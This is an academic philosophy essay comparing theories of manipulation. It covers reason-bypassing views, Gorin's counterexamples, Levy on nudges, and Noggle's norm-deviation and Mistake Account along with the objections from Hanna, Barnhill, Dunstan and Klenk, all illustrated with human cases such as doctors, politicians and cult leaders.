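Bypassing theories still have defenders in the debate about when people are responsible for what they do. De Marco defends them against an objection based on cases in which a natural force, not a person, makes the same change to someone's mind that a manipulator would. These cases show that bypassing is not sufficient for manipulation, whatever they show about responsibility. If a lightning strike gave Beth her new values, it would bypass her capacities as completely as the psychologists did, but nobody would have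 manipulated her.

Complete bypassing isn't necessary for manipulation either. In Gorin's *Election*, Jones is running for president and needs the votes of religious conservatives. He is very sceptical about God and Scripture, but he quotes Scripture in his speeches so that these voters will think he is like them. If some of them vote for him because of it, he has plausibly manipulated them. Yet his plan depends on their reasoning, since they have to infer from the quotations that he shares their outlook and treat this as a reason to vote for him. Ordinary lies also work through the victim's reasoning. Ruth, who cleans the house because Tom has invented a visit from her mother, reasons well from a false premise. A theory that requires complete bypassing would count neither Jones nor Tom as a manipulator, and so would leave out most of what it was supposed to explain.

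### Interfering with reason

A defender can reply that Jones engages the voters' reasoning but corrupts it, which is why the view includes the words "or subverts". Gorin therefore needs a definition of subversion. He begins with active interference, which means directly producing a psychological state incompatible with the proper functioning of the target's rational capacities.

This fits many familiar cases. In one that Gorin takes from Cave, a man has grudgingly agreed to go to a play. Halfway there, he triggers his companion's buried compulsion to check the stove. She turns back, and they miss the opening. The compulsion keeps her from acting on her decision to go. In another case, officials want a law that will tighten their hold on power. They frighten the public through a compliant press and then present the law as a security measure. Fearful citizens give too much weight to safety,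 and the law passes with little opposition.

But a manipulator doesn't have to cause the weakness he exploits. In *Futile Treatment*, Ms. Jackson is ninety and has perhaps six months to live. She demands an expensive and scarce treatment for an ailment that isn't threatening her life. Dr. Rasmussin has already decided not to provide it, because he thinks a younger or healthier patient should have it, but he doesn't want to hurt her by saying so. He knows that she regards no treatment as futile if it might improve her health or extend her life. So he tells her that 10% of patients who get the treatment do not survive, rather than that 90% do. She decides that it is too risky and turns it down, and he keeps her good opinion. Gorin judges that the doctor manipulates her, although he has only taken advantage of a bias she already had.

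Whether this case is a counterexample to the definition depends on how the framing works. If "10% do not survive" frightens Ms. Jackson, and her fear distorts her judgment, the doctor has produced a disruptive state after all, as the officials did on a larger scale. But Gorin's point also holds in cases without framing. It can be manipulative to wait until a friend is too tired to think a favour over before asking for it, even if the person asking did nothing to cause the tiredness.

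### Defeating the target's own purposes

Gorin next defines subversion in terms of the function of the rational capacities. On a narrow reading, this function is to help people achieve their ends, given what they already believe, value and prefer. An influence subverts these capacities if it changes people's behaviour through a process that impedes this function, whatever the source of the impediment. Dr. Rasmussin's wording now counts as subversion, because Ms. Jackson wants every chance of better health and a longer life, and it makes her turn down something she should want given that aim.

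In one of Gorin's counterexamples to this reading, a patient in a bout of severe depression finds it hard to make a decision that fits her considered judgments. Her doctor uses a framing effect to get her to make it, which amounts to a covert correction. The depression was already impeding her rational capacities, and the framing leads her to the decision they would have produced. Gorin calls the framing a kind of "proxy" for those capacities. He thinks the doctor manipulates her, and if so, a manipulator need not defeat the target's own purposes.

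In a note, Gorin considers the objection that this isn't manipulation. He suspects that people who raise it assume that manipulation is always wrong and see that the doctor does nothing wrong. He agrees that she doesn't act wrongly, all things considered, and he thinks her manipulation is not even pro tanto wrong, because the patient is not responding adequately to reasons and the doctor aims at what the patient, from her own point of view, has good reason to do. This puts him at odds with many bypassing theorists on the evaluation question too. Parmer, in *Manipulation in Work and Play*, points out that if bypassing is essential to manipulation and also explains why manipulation is wrong, then manipulation always has a wrong-making feature. On such a theory, the doctor's manipulation would be at least pro tanto wrong.

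One can also doubt Gorin's verdict for a reason unrelated to blame, which is that the doctor may only be helping the patient carry out a decision she has made, like a friend who walks her to the clinic. Gorin describes the case too briefly to rule this out. The patient may have concluded that this particular treatment is right but be unable to bring herself to say yes. But if she has only general views about her care, and the doctor applies them on her behalf, then the doctor does a good deal of the deciding.

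Gorin's argument also has a gap, because he doesn't consider partial bypassing. He uses *Election* to show that manipulators need not bypass reason completely, and the depressed patient to show that they need not subvert it in the narrow sense. But if the doctor's framing takes the place of the patient's rational capacities, it seems to bypass them at the decisive point, though not completely, since she has to understand what the doctor says. A defender of the view can accept Gorin's verdict on the doctor and still hold that manipulators either bypass reason at the decisive point or subvert it.

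Gorin's other counterexample, *Lucrative Suicide*, is not open to this reply because it involves no bypassing of reason. After long reflection, Jacques is convinced that without God, life would be meaningless and he would have no reason to go on living. He believes in God, so he wants to live. His cousin James stands to inherit money when Jacques dies. James finds the most powerful arguments against God's existence and presents them to Jacques, intending him to accept them and kill himself. Jacques thinks the arguments over, accepts them, and kills himself. James has not frightened Jacques or exploited a bias, and Jacques's act is rational given his beliefs and values.

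James is certainly wicked, but it is less clear that he is a manipulator. A sincere atheist who knew nothing of Jacques's views on suicide could have given him the same arguments, with the same result. The example also leaves open whether James passed on the best replies to his arguments. If he withheld them, he slanted the evidence, and a defender can say that this impeded Jacques's ability to assess his beliefs. If he presented both sides fairly and Jacques still found atheism more convincing, the charge of manipulation is much weaker, and it seems more natural to say that James used honest persuasion to bring about a death.

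### Leading the target away from good reasons

Gorin suggests a wider account of the rational capacities that would allow us to say that James manipulates Jacques. Their function, on this account, is to guide people toward what the existing reasons support, including reasons they have not recognized. If the absence of God would not in fact justify suicide, James has exploited Jacques's mistake and led him away from what he had reason to do. On this account, James subverts Jacques's rational capacities even though Jacques's thinking is consistent throughout.

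The wide reading leaves one important type of case unclear. Suppose that framing, rather than her rational capacities, leads a patient to the choice her reasons support. The framing has impeded those capacities if impeding them means replacing them, but not if it means producing the wrong choice. Gorin's definition mentions both the process and the function, so it doesn't settle the matter.

Gorin argues against the wide reading with two cases in which the influencer offers only good reasons. He thinks manipulators judge reasons by whether they work or, as Claudia Mills puts it, treat them as causal levers. When good reasons work better than bad ones, as they often do, a manipulator will use good ones.

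In *Trust Me*, someone plans to tell you an enormous lie in two months. You would not believe it from a person you hardly trusted, so he spends the two months earning your trust. He gives you sensible advice, makes sound arguments and true claims you can easily check, and criticizes people who lie. Then he has to leave the country for good and never tells the lie. If you later found the plan in his journal, Gorin thinks, you could reasonably say he had been manipulating you all along. Yet he engaged your rational capacities fully and made every effort to help you form true beliefs. Gorin adds that you had good reason to trust him during those months, since he never told the lie that would have given you a reason not to.

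This last claim is too quick. You had good reason to rely on what he said, but you presumably also came to believe, falsely, that he was honest, because he arranged your evidence to produce that belief. A defender of the wide reading can say that he used true statements to subvert your reasoning about his character. It is harder to describe your other beliefs and choices this way. Gorin holds that when you make a good choice because of the man's sensible advice, the choice is partly a product of manipulation. But if he told you that your brakes needed replacing, and they did, it is odd to say that he manipulated you into replacing them. He was using the advice to prepare a later deception, which is different from already manipulating you.

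*Global Warming* concerns a politician, Green, who is running for president only because she wants to cut greenhouse gas emissions. She knows she can't win if she openly makes this central to her platform, so she commissions polling advice and adopts the most popular position on every other issue, whatever she thinks of it. She argues persuasively for these policies, wins, and aggressively implements environmental policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin also stipulates that the popular policies are the right ones, so the voters supported her for good reasons, but he thinks she still acted manipulatively.

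But the voters were choosing a president as well as a list of policies, so what Green intended to do first, and most energetically, was relevant to their choice, and she played it down. Suppose she had announced that climate was her priority and that on everything else she would do what the polls favoured. She would still not have cared whether the arguments for her other policies were sound, but few people would call this manipulation. It looks more like an offer to the voters. Our sense that Green manipulates them therefore seems to depend on what she conceals, and a defender of the wide reading can say that withholding an important fact impedes people's ability to evaluate their options. But people often keep relevant facts to themselves without manipulating anyone, so the defender has to explain which omissions subvert reason.

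Klenk writes in *Interpersonal Manipulation* that counterexamples have crippled accounts of manipulation as the bypassing of rationality. This is true of the claim that manipulators bypass reason completely, and the active interference reading does little better. But it is too strong for the wide reading. Both cases against that reading involve a concealed plan, and they seem less clearly manipulative if we imagine the plan in the open. Someone who still thinks that Green manipulates voters after she has told them everything must find the fault in her indifference to the reasons she gives. That is Gorin's view, and he has since developed it into a theory on which manipulation is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons.

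### How much reasoning is enough

The bypassing view also faces a difficulty that does not depend on Gorin's cases. Most influences engage people's reasoning to some extent, so the view needs a threshold for how much engagement is enough for an influence not to count as bypassing reason. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that this threshold is hard to set at any level.

If manipulation must bypass reason, and only hypnosis, conditioning and subliminal messages do that, then hardly anything in ordinary life is manipulation. None of the tactics Irving might try on Tonya would count. A daughter whose father makes her feel guilty about a planned holiday still deliberates, though her deliberation may be distorted. She thinks about what he says, pictures him alone, and weighs his disappointment against her plans before she decides.

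If any non-rational influence counts as manipulation instead, the view is too broad. Raz's talk of perverting how people decide could be read this way. Graphic pictures of diseased lungs affect smokers who already know the risks and may learn nothing new from the pictures, but it is not obvious that a government manipulates smokers by printing them. People who appeal to the Golden Rule often want their listeners to feel what it would be like to be on the receiving end, and on this view that would be manipulation. So would dressing up for a job interview.

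An influential account in medical ethics, by Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King, counts nearly everything between rational persuasion and coercion as manipulation. Blumenthal-Barby (2012), in *Between Reason and Coercion*, notes that under this very loose definition, a professor who offers extra credit for attending a lecture manipulates her students, and so does a husband who flatters his wife to cheer her up after a hard day. She proposes replacing the label "manipulation" with "nonargumentative influence", which she divides into two types. *Reason-bypassing* influence, such as framing, defaults and subconscious cues, often escapes people's awareness. *Reason-countering* influence works through social pressure, emotion or desire, usually with the target's knowledge. The same kind of message can belong to either type. People who hear that 86% of the population wear seat belts may buckle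 up without realizing that the figure influenced them, whereas an employee whose boss announces a day for wearing "I got my flu shot" stickers knows that she is under pressure.

These categories describe the middle ground better than "manipulation" does, but they do not support the bypassing view. Blumenthal-Barby denies that influence which bypasses or counters reason always threatens autonomy, and she thinks it is a mistake to draw moral conclusions from the categories themselves. She also concedes that emotions and desires do not always lead people away from what they would have concluded by reasoning, which makes "reason-countering" a misleading name for some of the influences it covers.

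That concession suggests a better threshold, on which an appeal to emotion bypasses or subverts reason only if it makes people respond to something more or less strongly than it deserves. Blumenthal-Barby imagines a doctor who shows a patient a vivid video of what may happen if he refuses surgery, because she thinks it will make him appreciate the consequences in a way that talking would not. The video has arguably helped him to reason if it makes him take a real danger as seriously as it deserves, but it has not if it terrifies him about a remote possibility. The same test separates honest warnings on cigarette packets from the officials' campaign of fear.

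The test gives plausible results, but the idea of bypassing plays no part in it. The doctor uses the same psychological mechanism in both versions of the video, which differ in whether the patient's fear fits the facts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes a similar objection. Once we allow that some emotional appeals are rational, we have to ask which ones are manipulative, which is close to the question the idea of bypassing reason was supposed to answer.

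Sunstein's definition has the same difficulty, because it counts influence as manipulative when it does not *sufficiently* engage people's capacity for reflection. The test cases in his 2025 book include frightening cigarette warnings and a hotel that advertises rooms at "just $200 a night" without mentioning $90 of extra fees. The hotel case is easy because the guests lack a fact they need, but smokers may have all the facts, and the definition does not specify how much reflection they are entitled to.

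### Whether nudges give people reasons

Levy's account of nudges partly answers the charge that the bypassing view condemns too much. Critics of nudges say that nudges bypass reasoning, and defenders usually reply that such bypassing is unavoidable. In *Nudge, nudge, wink, wink*, Levy (2019) rejects the shared assumption that nudges bypass reasoning. He argues that well-designed nudges give reasons to mental mechanisms whose function is to respond to reasons of that kind. Responding appropriately to a reason means changing one's confidence or inclination to act by as much as the reason warrants, which does not require conscious deliberation.

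Framing is one of his main examples. When a doctor says "90% survive", her patient may take the wording as an implicit recommendation, and it is rational to rely on a recommendation from someone who knows more. This holds even if the patient would have refused had the doctor described the same facts differently, just as it is not irrational to order a dish only because the waiter recommended it.

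Levy treats defaults in the same way. In one experiment, researchers described a patient to lung specialists, and 54% said they would order a CT scan. Other specialists learned that someone had already ordered the scan but that nobody had performed it yet, and 71% let it go ahead rather than cancel it. The researchers saw a bias, because the patient's symptoms were the same in both conditions. Levy replies that another doctor's decision to order a scan is itself evidence that the patient needs one. People also rely more on such cues when they are tired or busy. Levy thinks this makes sense because they are temporarily less able to judge for themselves, so it need not show that the cues exploit lazy thinking.

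Levy admits that these mechanisms can go wrong. Candidates at the top of a ballot gain a small advantage, although ballot order is usually alphabetical or random and doesn't reflect merit. Levy suggests that voters treat the position as a recommendation when it isn't one. He denies that this makes the mechanism unintelligent, since conscious reasoning also goes wrong when it starts from bad information. Parmer focuses on the person being nudged and reaches a compatible conclusion, that many of the mental shortcuts nudges rely on are good rules for reasoning and that people can set them aside when they see a better way to think.

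If Levy is right, the bypassing view no longer has to condemn every nudge, but bypassing also doesn't distinguish manipulative nudges from innocent ones. Dr. Rasmussin tells Ms. Jackson that 10% of patients do not survive. If she hears this as a recommendation, she takes him to mean that the treatment is too dangerous for her, when he actually thinks it would be wasted on her. Her reasoning works normally, but he has given her a misleading cue. Levy says much the same about harmful nudges in general. He thinks they bypass reasoning no more than lies do, and that they undermine people's autonomy by giving them bad reasons.

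It is also unclear whether framing works as a recommendation. A patient might respond to the wording because it suggests what the doctor thinks, or because "survive" is comforting and "die" is frightening. We could test this by telling patients that a coin toss determined the wording. If the framing effect disappeared, this would support Levy. If it persisted, patients would be responding to something they knew was not a recommendation. Like Douglas's woman who treats every dropped receipt as a hint, a patient who would give in to a reassuring word from anyone may be following a doctor's recommendation only by coincidence.

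### Undermining reason without bypassing it

The easiest way to defend the view against Gorin's cases was to count partial bypassing, so that an influence bypasses reason if its decisive step does not involve the target's rational capacities. On this version, the depressed patient's doctor manipulates her. But so does a government that puts vivid warnings on cigarettes, if the vividness tips the smoker's decision and the smoker learns nothing from it. A defender can exclude the warnings by requiring that the influence also make people reason or respond worse, but this excludes the doctor too, because the doctor's framing leaves the patient no worse at deciding than her illness had already made her. It is hard to find a version of the bypassing view that counts the doctor as a manipulator but not the government.

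Some recent philosophers accept this result and abandon the bypassing account. Jason Hanna suggested in 2015 that manipulation, or at least some types of it, is the intentional use of non-rational means that make the target's deliberation worse. Under this definition, the warnings are not manipulative, and the doctor probably isn't either.

Massimo Renzo's 2025 account is the most developed version of this idea. Renzo holds that manipulators use people's rational faculties rather than bypass them. They intentionally interfere with a person's efforts to respond to her reasons so that she falls short, either by failing to do what she has reason to do or by doing it for the wrong reason. This account easily handles Jones, whose plan depends on his voters' ability to draw inferences, and it explains why manipulators so often need targets who can think. It also covers James, provided that Jacques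 had good reason to live.

For covert corrections, the most important part of Renzo's account is that a person can fall short by doing the right thing for the wrong reason. If the doctor's wording moves the depressed patient, rather than the judgments that support the choice, then the patient does what she has reason to do, but not for that reason. She falls short even though the outcome is good. But Renzo also requires that the influencer intend the shortfall, and the doctor intends her patient to choose well. She knows that her wording will lead the patient to a choice that the patient's own judgment can't lead her to at the moment, but she would be delighted if that judgment did so instead. On Renzo's account, whether the doctor manipulates her patient depends on whether someone who knowingly uses such a method also intends the shortfall that comes with it.

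## Manipulation as pushing someone below the influencer's own standards

Renzo requires that manipulators intend their targets to fall short. Noggle had already proposed a similar intention in *Manipulative Actions* (1996), where he holds that people act manipulatively when they try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short, or further short, of the ideals that govern them. What those ideals require depends on the influencer's own opinion. This is the norm-deviation view, which other philosophers call the trickery account.

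Noggle wanted a definition that would fit very different examples. A swindler poses as a police officer and asks a woman to withdraw her savings. Satan reminds Christ, who is fasting, that he could turn stones into bread. An adult sulks until his friend gives in. According to a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, his students paid attention to him only when he stepped towards the door, until he was lecturing from the hallway. Only some of these people deceive anyone, but Noggle thinks they all try to lead someone astray.

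### Psychological levers and their ideal settings

The word "manipulation" suggests operating a person like a machine. Noggle uses this image to describe belief, desire and emotion as psychological levers. Each lever has an ideal setting, and a manipulator tries to move at least one of them away from it.

Beliefs ought to be true, so lying is manipulation. People also ought to attend to all the true beliefs that are relevant to their decision, and only to those. This ideal for attention explains how someone can manipulate without saying anything false. A charity that collects for a good cause without mentioning how much of the money goes to its managers' salaries keeps donors from considering a relevant fact. Iago does the reverse when he makes Othello dwell on a misplaced handkerchief. A manipulator can also distract someone from the important facts by mentioning many unimportant ones.

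A desire is at its ideal setting when it matches the person's own beliefs about what she has most reason to do. Temptation moves the desire away from that setting. Christ believes that he should go on fasting, and Satan tries to make him want bread more than he wants to continue. Noggle calls the state that temptation produces motivational akrasia, from the Greek word philosophers use for acting against one's own judgment of what is best. Skinner's students produced a different mismatch, because they gave him a desire to move towards the door without any belief that he had a reason to.

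Emotions ought to suit the situation. In one of Noggle's examples, Mary has to cancel a picnic with Peter and Paul. Paul dislikes her and tries to make Peter angry with her, although only regret would be fitting. Emotions also direct attention, as when fear makes someone notice an approaching tornado. Ideally, they make each thing stand out only as much as it matters. Hansel and Gretel take turns choosing where to eat. It is Gretel's turn, and Hansel sulks because he wants Chinese food. She already knows what he prefers, so he doesn't need to change any of her beliefs. He wants her sympathy to make her give his preference more weight than it should have when the choice is hers.

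In Noggle's theory, all the levers are inside the target. Joel Rudinow describes a case in which a psychiatric clinic refuses to admit a man named Smith. Smith then climbs a water tower and makes a scene, and the police who talk him down bring him back and suggest that the clinic admit him. In 1996 Noggle hesitated to call this manipulation, because Smith changes the clinic's circumstances. He compared the difference between changing someone's circumstances and operating their levers to the difference between herding cattle and riding a horse. In *Manipulation in Politics*, Noggle (2021) says that Smith manipulates the police psychologically, by making them believe that he is a danger to himself, and manipulates the clinic's admitting officer situationally, by leaving him little choice. The theory of levers fits what Smith does to the police. It applies less clearly to the admitting officer,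 who may judge the new situation perfectly well.

The same technique can be manipulative on one occasion and innocent on another, because manipulation depends on the direction of the push rather than the method. Describing starving children in vivid detail is not manipulative if the speaker does it so that the listener will give their suffering the weight it deserves. A psychologist who uses conditioning to give a patient desires that match the patient's own beliefs is practising therapy. Noggle calls such influence non-rational counselling. The most plausible way to separate honest cigarette warnings from campaigns of fear was to ask whether the fear fitted the danger. Noggle bases his theory on a similar test, but asks whether the influencer thinks the fear fits.

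The theory also covers open manipulation. Adams never hides his wish to see Wilson drink, but he tries to make her desire for alcohol overpower her judgment, so he acts manipulatively. Claudia Mills proposed a related view in 1995, that manipulators present reasons they know to be bad as good ones. Noggle objects that some manipulators change a desire or an emotion without offering any reasons.

### Whose ideals count

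People often disagree about what the ideals require. One person thinks anger is fitting where another thinks only annoyance is, and nobody has a procedure for working out which facts are relevant to a choice. The theory therefore has to specify which standards count. Noggle chooses the influencer's standards, rather than the target's or objectively correct ones, if there are any.

Noggle's main argument is an analogy with lying. Someone who says a shop is shut while believing it is open is lying, even if the shop has in fact closed early. Similarly, he thinks, someone who stirs up anger they consider groundless acts manipulatively even if the anger turns out to be justified. He adds that influencers can know what they regard as ideal for someone, but may not know what is objectively appropriate or what the target thinks. Forbidding manipulation would make little sense if people couldn't tell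 when they were doing it.

Dunstan (2023), in *Manipulation and Influence*, also defends using the influencer's standards, with further examples. Scholars once taught their apprentices that health depends on a balance of four bodily fluids. The theory was false, but it would be strange to call the teachers manipulative when they believed it. The target's standards do not work either. If someone tells a lie that his victim already believes, he moves her no further from what she considers ideal, yet he has still acted deceptively.

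The analogy with lying is most convincing for beliefs. Noggle extends it to desires and emotions for the sake of symmetry. But while a liar knows he does not believe what he is saying, people who try to influence each other's feelings often have no opinion about how much anger or guilt would be fitting.

Judging influence by the influencer's own standards has an uncomfortable result, which Noggle accepts. A sincere racist who stirs up racial fear does not act manipulatively, because he thinks the fear is warranted. Nor does a child who sulks because she honestly believes that her wishes matter more than anyone else's. Gillian Brock asked Noggle about an advertiser who uses non-rational persuasion but believes in the product. He replies that the sincere advertiser does not manipulate, just as a man who sincerely preaches that the earth is flat does not lie. He stresses that such people can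 still be open to other criticism. The sincere racist may even be worse than someone who only pretends to be racist in order to manipulate, because his racist beliefs are real.

It can also be very hard to know whether someone has acted manipulatively. Suppose Smith makes Jones angry. To judge Smith, we need to know how much anger he thinks is fitting, how angry he thought Jones already was, and what effect he expected to have. Noggle concludes that we should encourage people to feel guilty about their own manipulative acts, because blaming and punishing others for theirs would too often be guesswork. Covert corrections have the same problem, since two advisers could say the same words to the same patient and differ only in how much fear each thinks she should feel.

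### The sincere cult leader

Jason Hanna thinks Noggle's theory excuses too much when the influencer is sincere. He imagines a religious cult leader who recruits followers with the usual non-coercive tactics of such groups and sincerely believes that these tactics improve people's ability to see the truth and decide prudently whether to join. On Noggle's theory, the leader does not act manipulatively, because he is moving the recruits towards the ideals as he understands them. Hanna finds this hard to accept and proposes objective standards instead, so that what matters is whether an influence actually makes the target's deliberation worse.

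Dunstan tries to show that the cult leader is manipulative while still judging him by his own standards. Cults often use "love bombing", which means showering newcomers with affection until they trust the group. Dunstan argues that this affection is by definition exaggerated. If so, the leader intends recruits to hold a false belief about how much the members care for them, and he acts manipulatively even if he thinks this false belief will lead them to the truth.

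This reply to Hanna's case works if the leader knows that the affection is false, but the case doesn't need that detail. Suppose the members really are delighted by every newcomer, and the leader keeps recruits singing late into the night because he believes that tiredness opens the mind. He then intends no shortfall of any kind. Dunstan also suggests that some techniques, such as conditioning, are manipulative whenever someone knowingly uses them. That would count more cult leaders as manipulative, but it conflicts with Noggle's view of the therapist, who uses conditioning to bring a patient's desires into line with the patient's beliefs. It also brings back the list of inherently manipulative methods that Noggle set out to avoid.

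Dunstan's objection to objective standards is weaker against Hanna than it first appears. Hanna's definition requires non-rational means, so it does not apply to a teacher who gives honest arguments for a false medical theory. It may apply to devout parents who raise their child in a false religion with hymns and candlelight, if the upbringing makes the child a worse judge of religious questions. The parents would then be manipulating their child with no way of knowing it. Someone who thinks manipulation requires some insincerity will find this as implausible as Hanna finds the conclusion that the cult leader is not manipulating anyone.

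### Self-interest and the guilt trip

In another variant, Anne Barnhill (2014) defines manipulation as directly influencing someone so that her beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals for them, in ways that are typically not in her self-interest or are likely not to be in the present context. The definition concerns what happens to the target and does not include an attempt to lead her astray.

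One of Barnhill's examples shows why self-interest matters to her account. A president who went to Yale feels a competitive malice towards graduates of Princeton. His adviser thinks winning re-election would be good for him but worries that he isn't trying hard enough, so she reminds him that his opponent went to Princeton. Barnhill does not regard this as manipulation because the malice, though it may be childish, helps him do what is in his interest.

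Dunstan objects with a version of the case in which the opponent went somewhere else and the adviser lies about it. The false belief serves the president just as well, but the adviser has clearly manipulated him. This would refute a definition that required harm on every occasion, and both Dunstan and Klenk read Barnhill's definition in roughly this way. Her wording is more flexible. Falling for a lie is *typically* not in a person's interest, so she can count the lying adviser as a manipulator even though this lie helps. But then much depends on how we describe the shortfall. The truthful adviser arouses something we could describe either as a competitive spirit, which usually helps a candidate, or as childish malice, which usually doesn't help anyone. Dunstan would rather say that the truthful adviser may consider the rivalry appropriate for this president, whatever she would think of it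 in herself, in which case she isn't trying to make him fall short.

The variants have different implications for Barnhill's example of a guilt trip, in which a father wants his daughter to give up her New York holiday and thinks she should feel guilty about her plans. On Noggle's theory he does not act manipulatively, however unreasonable he is, because he wants her to feel what he thinks she should. On a theory with objective standards, he manipulates her if she has nothing to feel guilty about. Barnhill's condition about self-interest probably has the same implication, since people who give up their plans out of undeserved guilt are usually worse off for it.

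The verdicts change if the father aims for a different amount of guilt. He may think that his daughter should feel a twinge but aim for enough misery to make her cancel, because he knows a twinge won't stop her. He then intends an emotion that he considers excessive, so he acts manipulatively on Noggle's theory too. Or he may privately think that she has every right to go, when in fact she had promised to spend the week looking after him and should feel some guilt. If he aims for only that much guilt, he acts manipulatively by his own standards but not by objective ones.

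According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Barnhill suspects that ordinary usage is inconsistent about whose standards count. That seems right, since people say the father is manipulating his daughter but also defend him by saying he isn't being manipulative because he is genuinely hurt. If so, we can't use cases like this to settle the dispute between Noggle and Hanna, and it may matter more why someone is asking. Someone judging the father's character needs to know what he believed. But his daughter has to decide whether to go to New York, so she needs to know whether the guilt is deserved, and she can learn little about that from his sincerity.

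### Pressure and the Mistake Account

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nagging, peer pressure, charm offensives and emotional blackmail do not seem to trick anyone into a faulty state of mind. Klenk makes this the first of three objections to the theory in *Interpersonal Manipulation*. In one of his examples, Mark, a terrible cook who does not take rejection well, tells his wife Carola that he will hurt himself if she doesn't eat his food. In another, Taylor hates drinking but feels that he has to drink to keep living cheaply in a fraternity house. Klenk does not see anyone in these cases trying to make the target violate an ideal for belief, desire or emotion.

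One response is to divide manipulation into trickery and pressure, but this doesn't explain why both are manipulation. In *Pressure, trickery, and a unified account of manipulation*, Noggle (2020) argues that both are attempts to get someone to make a mistake. Trickery aims to make the target adopt a faulty state of mind, while pressure aims to make the target act against their own judgment. Noggle argues that manipulative pressure works only if the target does act in this way, which philosophers call acting akratically. For example, a parent who believes her son is too young for a phone might buy him one after weeks of nagging, to get a quiet evening, although she still thinks it is the wrong decision. She has no false belief, but she has made a mistake by her own standards.

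Noggle's 2025 book, *Manipulation: Its Nature, Mechanisms, and Moral Status*, develops this into the Mistake Account, on which all ordinary manipulation induces mistakes. The 1996 theory was already close to this, since it treated temptation as an attempt to produce akrasia. But the new account treats some sincere influencers differently. A teenager may honestly believe that his mother ought to buy the phone. If he sets out to wear her down until she acts against her own judgment, he is still trying to cause a mistake, because an act is akratic when it goes against the judgment of the person who acts.

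The theory does less well when giving in is sensible. Another parent might decide that peace at home is worth the price of a phone. She acts on her judgment, so she is not akratic, but her son has nagged her in exactly the same way. Noggle could reply that the son was trying to make her act akratically, but that she made a bargain with him instead. He can say this if manipulation is an attempt, as he held in 1996 and 2020. The reply is harder to reconcile with a definition of manipulation as influence that works by inducing a mistake.

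Carola's case is similar. If Mark really would hurt himself, she plainly has most reason to eat the bad dinner, and his threat may be closer to coercion. If he is bluffing and she believes him, he has tricked her. She acts akratically only if she sees through the threat, judges that she should refuse, and gives in anyway. Taylor's case is harder to assess because Klenk doesn't mention anyone who is trying to influence him. His housemates may have made drinking a condition of renting a cheap room, and he may think the room worth it. Noggle can therefore give a verdict on each version, but doing so departs somewhat from ordinary usage. Most people would call Mark's threat manipulative without first asking whether Carola was right to give in.

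The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open whether manipulative pressure works through akrasia, and refers to Shlomo Cohen's discussion in *The Concept and Ethics of Manipulation* (2025). Cohen doubts that all manipulation has a single thing in common, and regards it as a cluster concept whose instances resemble the clearest cases to different degrees. He thinks that calling something manipulation means seeing it as treating a person like a mechanism, and that this description fits better when the influence has features such as exploiting a vulnerability, concealment and unwelcome effects. This is close to Noggle's image of levers, except that the manipulator need not move them in the wrong direction. A person who wears someone down with nagging could therefore be a manipulator whether or not the target makes a mistake. Cohen returned to the subject in *On Noggle's "Mistake Account"*,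 part of a debate between the two that De Marco and Davies edited for the *Journal of Practical Ethics* in 2026.

### Using people's sound responses against them

Gorin argued that manipulators can work through a person's sound reasoning, and Klenk uses this point against Noggle. Klenk calls such cases hijacking. In one, a politician agrees with the political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels that voters are irrational. He makes sexist comments to provoke the opposition. Their anger dismays his own supporters and undecided voters, which benefits him. Klenk says that because anger is a reasonable response to sexism, the politician isn't trying to make his opponents' emotions fall short of any ideal.

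An example in a note to Noggle's 1996 paper suggests a reply. Two people are rivals for the affection of a third. One of them is a chemist who bores everyone at dinner once he starts thinking aloud about his work, so his rival mentions a new finding in his field. The chemist may be grateful for the news, but Noggle still counts this as manipulation, because the rival means to distract him from what she takes to be the situation at hand. The politician may be doing the same to his opponents. Their anger fits the insult, but he wants it to take up attention they need for the campaign. He is also targeting undecided voters, whom he expects to hold the anger against the people he insulted. Klenk describes him as believing that voters are irrational. If he thinks this reaction is irrational too, he is trying to lead the voters astray by his own standards.

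Klenk's other politician finds that voters care about the environment. She wins the election by giving them good arguments for protecting it, although she doesn't care about it at all. Accepting good arguments for a true conclusion is reasonable, so the voters don't seem to fall short of any norm. Klenk considers the answer that they violate a norm against acting on insincere influence, but he objects that this is nearly circular, because it defines manipulation as the attempt to make people violate a norm against being manipulated. He concludes that it must be the politician who violates a norm, one of honest motives, which was not part of Noggle's theory.

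Noggle doesn't need either norm. If the politician wants voters to believe that she shares their concern, she is trying to give them a false belief, which violates the ordinary ideal that beliefs be true. This holds even if the voters have good evidence for what they believe about her. Klenk makes this reply easier when he later refers to her "true disgust for environmental policies", which is much stronger than not caring. Voters who miss that disgust are badly mistaken about what she might do in office. As with Gorin's politician Green, the charge of manipulation would be weaker if she were open about her motives.

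Some philosophers do apply a norm to the influencer. Under the political theorist Keith Dowding's conditions for ideal democratic persuasion, speakers may not appeal to reasons they do not accept or to emotions they do not share. Klenk's politician may break this rule, but so may a barrister who puts a client's best case forward. Few people would call that manipulation if everyone in court knows what barristers do.

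### Faulty means to a good end

Klenk's remaining objection concerns paternalistic manipulation, which aims at the target's own good. Klenk thinks that a school cafeteria manager acts manipulatively if he uses placement to steer children towards healthy food. But the manager wants the children to eat well and has no wish for them to think badly. If they choose by a poor process, he at most accepts this as a side effect. Gorin's verdict that the depressed patient's doctor manipulates her raises a similar difficulty, because the doctor also means well. Noggle's theory can therefore seem to leave no room for paternalistic manipulation.

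This complaint is mistaken as a general one, because people can intend a bad state of mind as a means to something good. Dunstan imagines a man whose friend smokes heavily and believes in conspiracy theories. The man tells his friend that the government uses nicotine to dull people's minds, hoping this will make him quit. He cares only about his friend's health, but he intends the false belief because his plan depends on it, so he acts manipulatively on Noggle's theory. Noggle discusses people who put someone in a non-ideal state to bring her to an ideal one later, and calls this benevolent or paternalistic manipulation. It might be permissible, depending on how important the final state is and how far the intermediate one falls short of the ideal.

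The ideal for desires allows for another kind of benevolent manipulation, which requires no false belief. Suppose a runner is convinced that she should train on an injured knee. A friend who knows better brings over a film she has been longing to see, hoping she will give in and stay on the sofa. The friend thinks she has most reason to rest. But he is trying to give her a strongest desire that conflicts with her own judgment, and such a desire is non-ideal by Noggle's definition.

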